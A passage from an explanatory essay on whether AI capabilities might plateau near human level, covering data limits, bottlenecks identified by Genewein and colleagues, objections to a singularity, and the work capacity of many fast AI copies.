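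- **Get better data.** There is no known limit, but the system has to collect the data from the world.

He concludes that a system can't improve much by rewriting its own code and would mainly need faster hardware and better data. He admits this isn't decisive.

This analysis gives no reason to put the limit near human level. People don't come close to applying Bayes' rule exactly, so even perfect use of existing data would be a large improvement. The prior is also less fixed in practice than in the definition, because developers can choose a network design that suits the problem, and a model that has learned one subject starts the next with better expectations.

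AlphaFold and the neural weather models beat earlier methods by learning from data that scientists had already collected, so people in these fields had not extracted everything useful from it. In the Fragile Families Challenge, however, 160 teams could barely improve on a four-variable model. Benthall's argument that more intelligence would add little without more data may be right about such tasks.

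Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. A model that repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered output can get worse. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, avoided this because every game had a clear result. Developers are trying to get similar feedback from simulations, automatically checked problems and records of agents at work. Genewein and colleagues expect a shortage of data to slow progress more than stop it.

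The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the hypothesis that self-improvement will lead to a singularity. He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that growth runs into bottlenecks and physical constraints, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, a strong assumption.

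These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion. They are much weaker reasons to expect AI to stop near human ability, since it could pass that level slowly. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. They argue that a company with AI researchers as good as human ones could run 18 times as many of them within hours by taking chips away from other work. The extra AI researchers would still have to wait for experiments.

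### Obstacles that could stop AI near human level

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have classified the ways in which humanity might survive AI. In one, which they call a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. This requires more than a limit on how clever a single system can be. A plateau well above human level wouldn't be enough, and one at human level might not be either if people could run millions of copies.

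Genewein and colleagues list seven possible bottlenecks between human-level AI and superintelligence:

- a shortage of good data;
- the cost in money, energy and materials;
- the limits of current neural networks;
- research getting harder;
- the abstraction barrier;
- the evaluation problem;
- a deliberate slowdown.

They regard the importance of each as an open question, and for each they suggest something that could offset it.

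Most of these limits could stop AI at any level. If developers ran short of electricity, for instance, progress would slow at whatever level AI had reached, and it would be a coincidence if that were close to human ability. The abstraction barrier and the evaluation problem are different because they involve human concepts and human judges.

A deliberate slowdown could also stop AI near human level. This would not be a coincidence, because people might tolerate AI until it could replace most workers or escape their control, and then demand that governments halt its development. Such a plateau would not show how capable AI could become, and it would last only as long as governments could enforce the halt. Genewein and colleagues note that economic and military competition would work against one.

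### Human-level AI that is fast and easy to copy

Even if AI levels off and no system ever becomes better than a skilled person at any single task, Genewein and colleagues think large groups of AIs would be unlikely to plateau near human level. They list several advantages of digital systems that grow with more or faster computers. An AI can read several books in seconds, think faster, hold far more in its working memory and move to better hardware. Developers can also copy it exactly, including everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience.

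Speed and copying greatly increase how much work AI can do. A person works about 2,000 hours a year. An AI that ran all 8,760 hours of the year at ten times human speed, the low end of Amodei's estimate, would do about 44 years of human work in that time. To meet Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, AI would have to outperform at least about ten thousand experts working for ten years, in perhaps a tenth of the time. Those experts would do 100,000 years of work. About 2,300 copies of the AI could do that much in one year.

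If one copy learns from a mistake, developers can also pass the lesson on to all the others. Genewein and colleagues caution that a system can't always learn to make good decisions just by watching what another system did.

A single AI that matched the best specialist in every field would also have a breadth of expertise that no individual has. A doctor who wants help from a statistician and a chemist has to find them and explain the problem, but the AI would already have expertise in all three subjects. Genewein and colleagues place such a system between ordinary human-level AI and superintelligence.

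The figure of 2,300 copies measures only the amount of work. Some steps in a project must be done in order, and many have to wait for experiments. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, as the language models that judged mathematics answers did. Human organisations benefit from members with different training and experience, and nobody knows how far copies of one system can gain the same benefit by specialising.

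The gain from running many copies of an AI depends on the work. A software company with 10,000 separate bugs could give one to each copy and finish in days. A mathematician stuck on a proof that needs one new idea may get nothing from 10,000 copies if they all overlook that idea.
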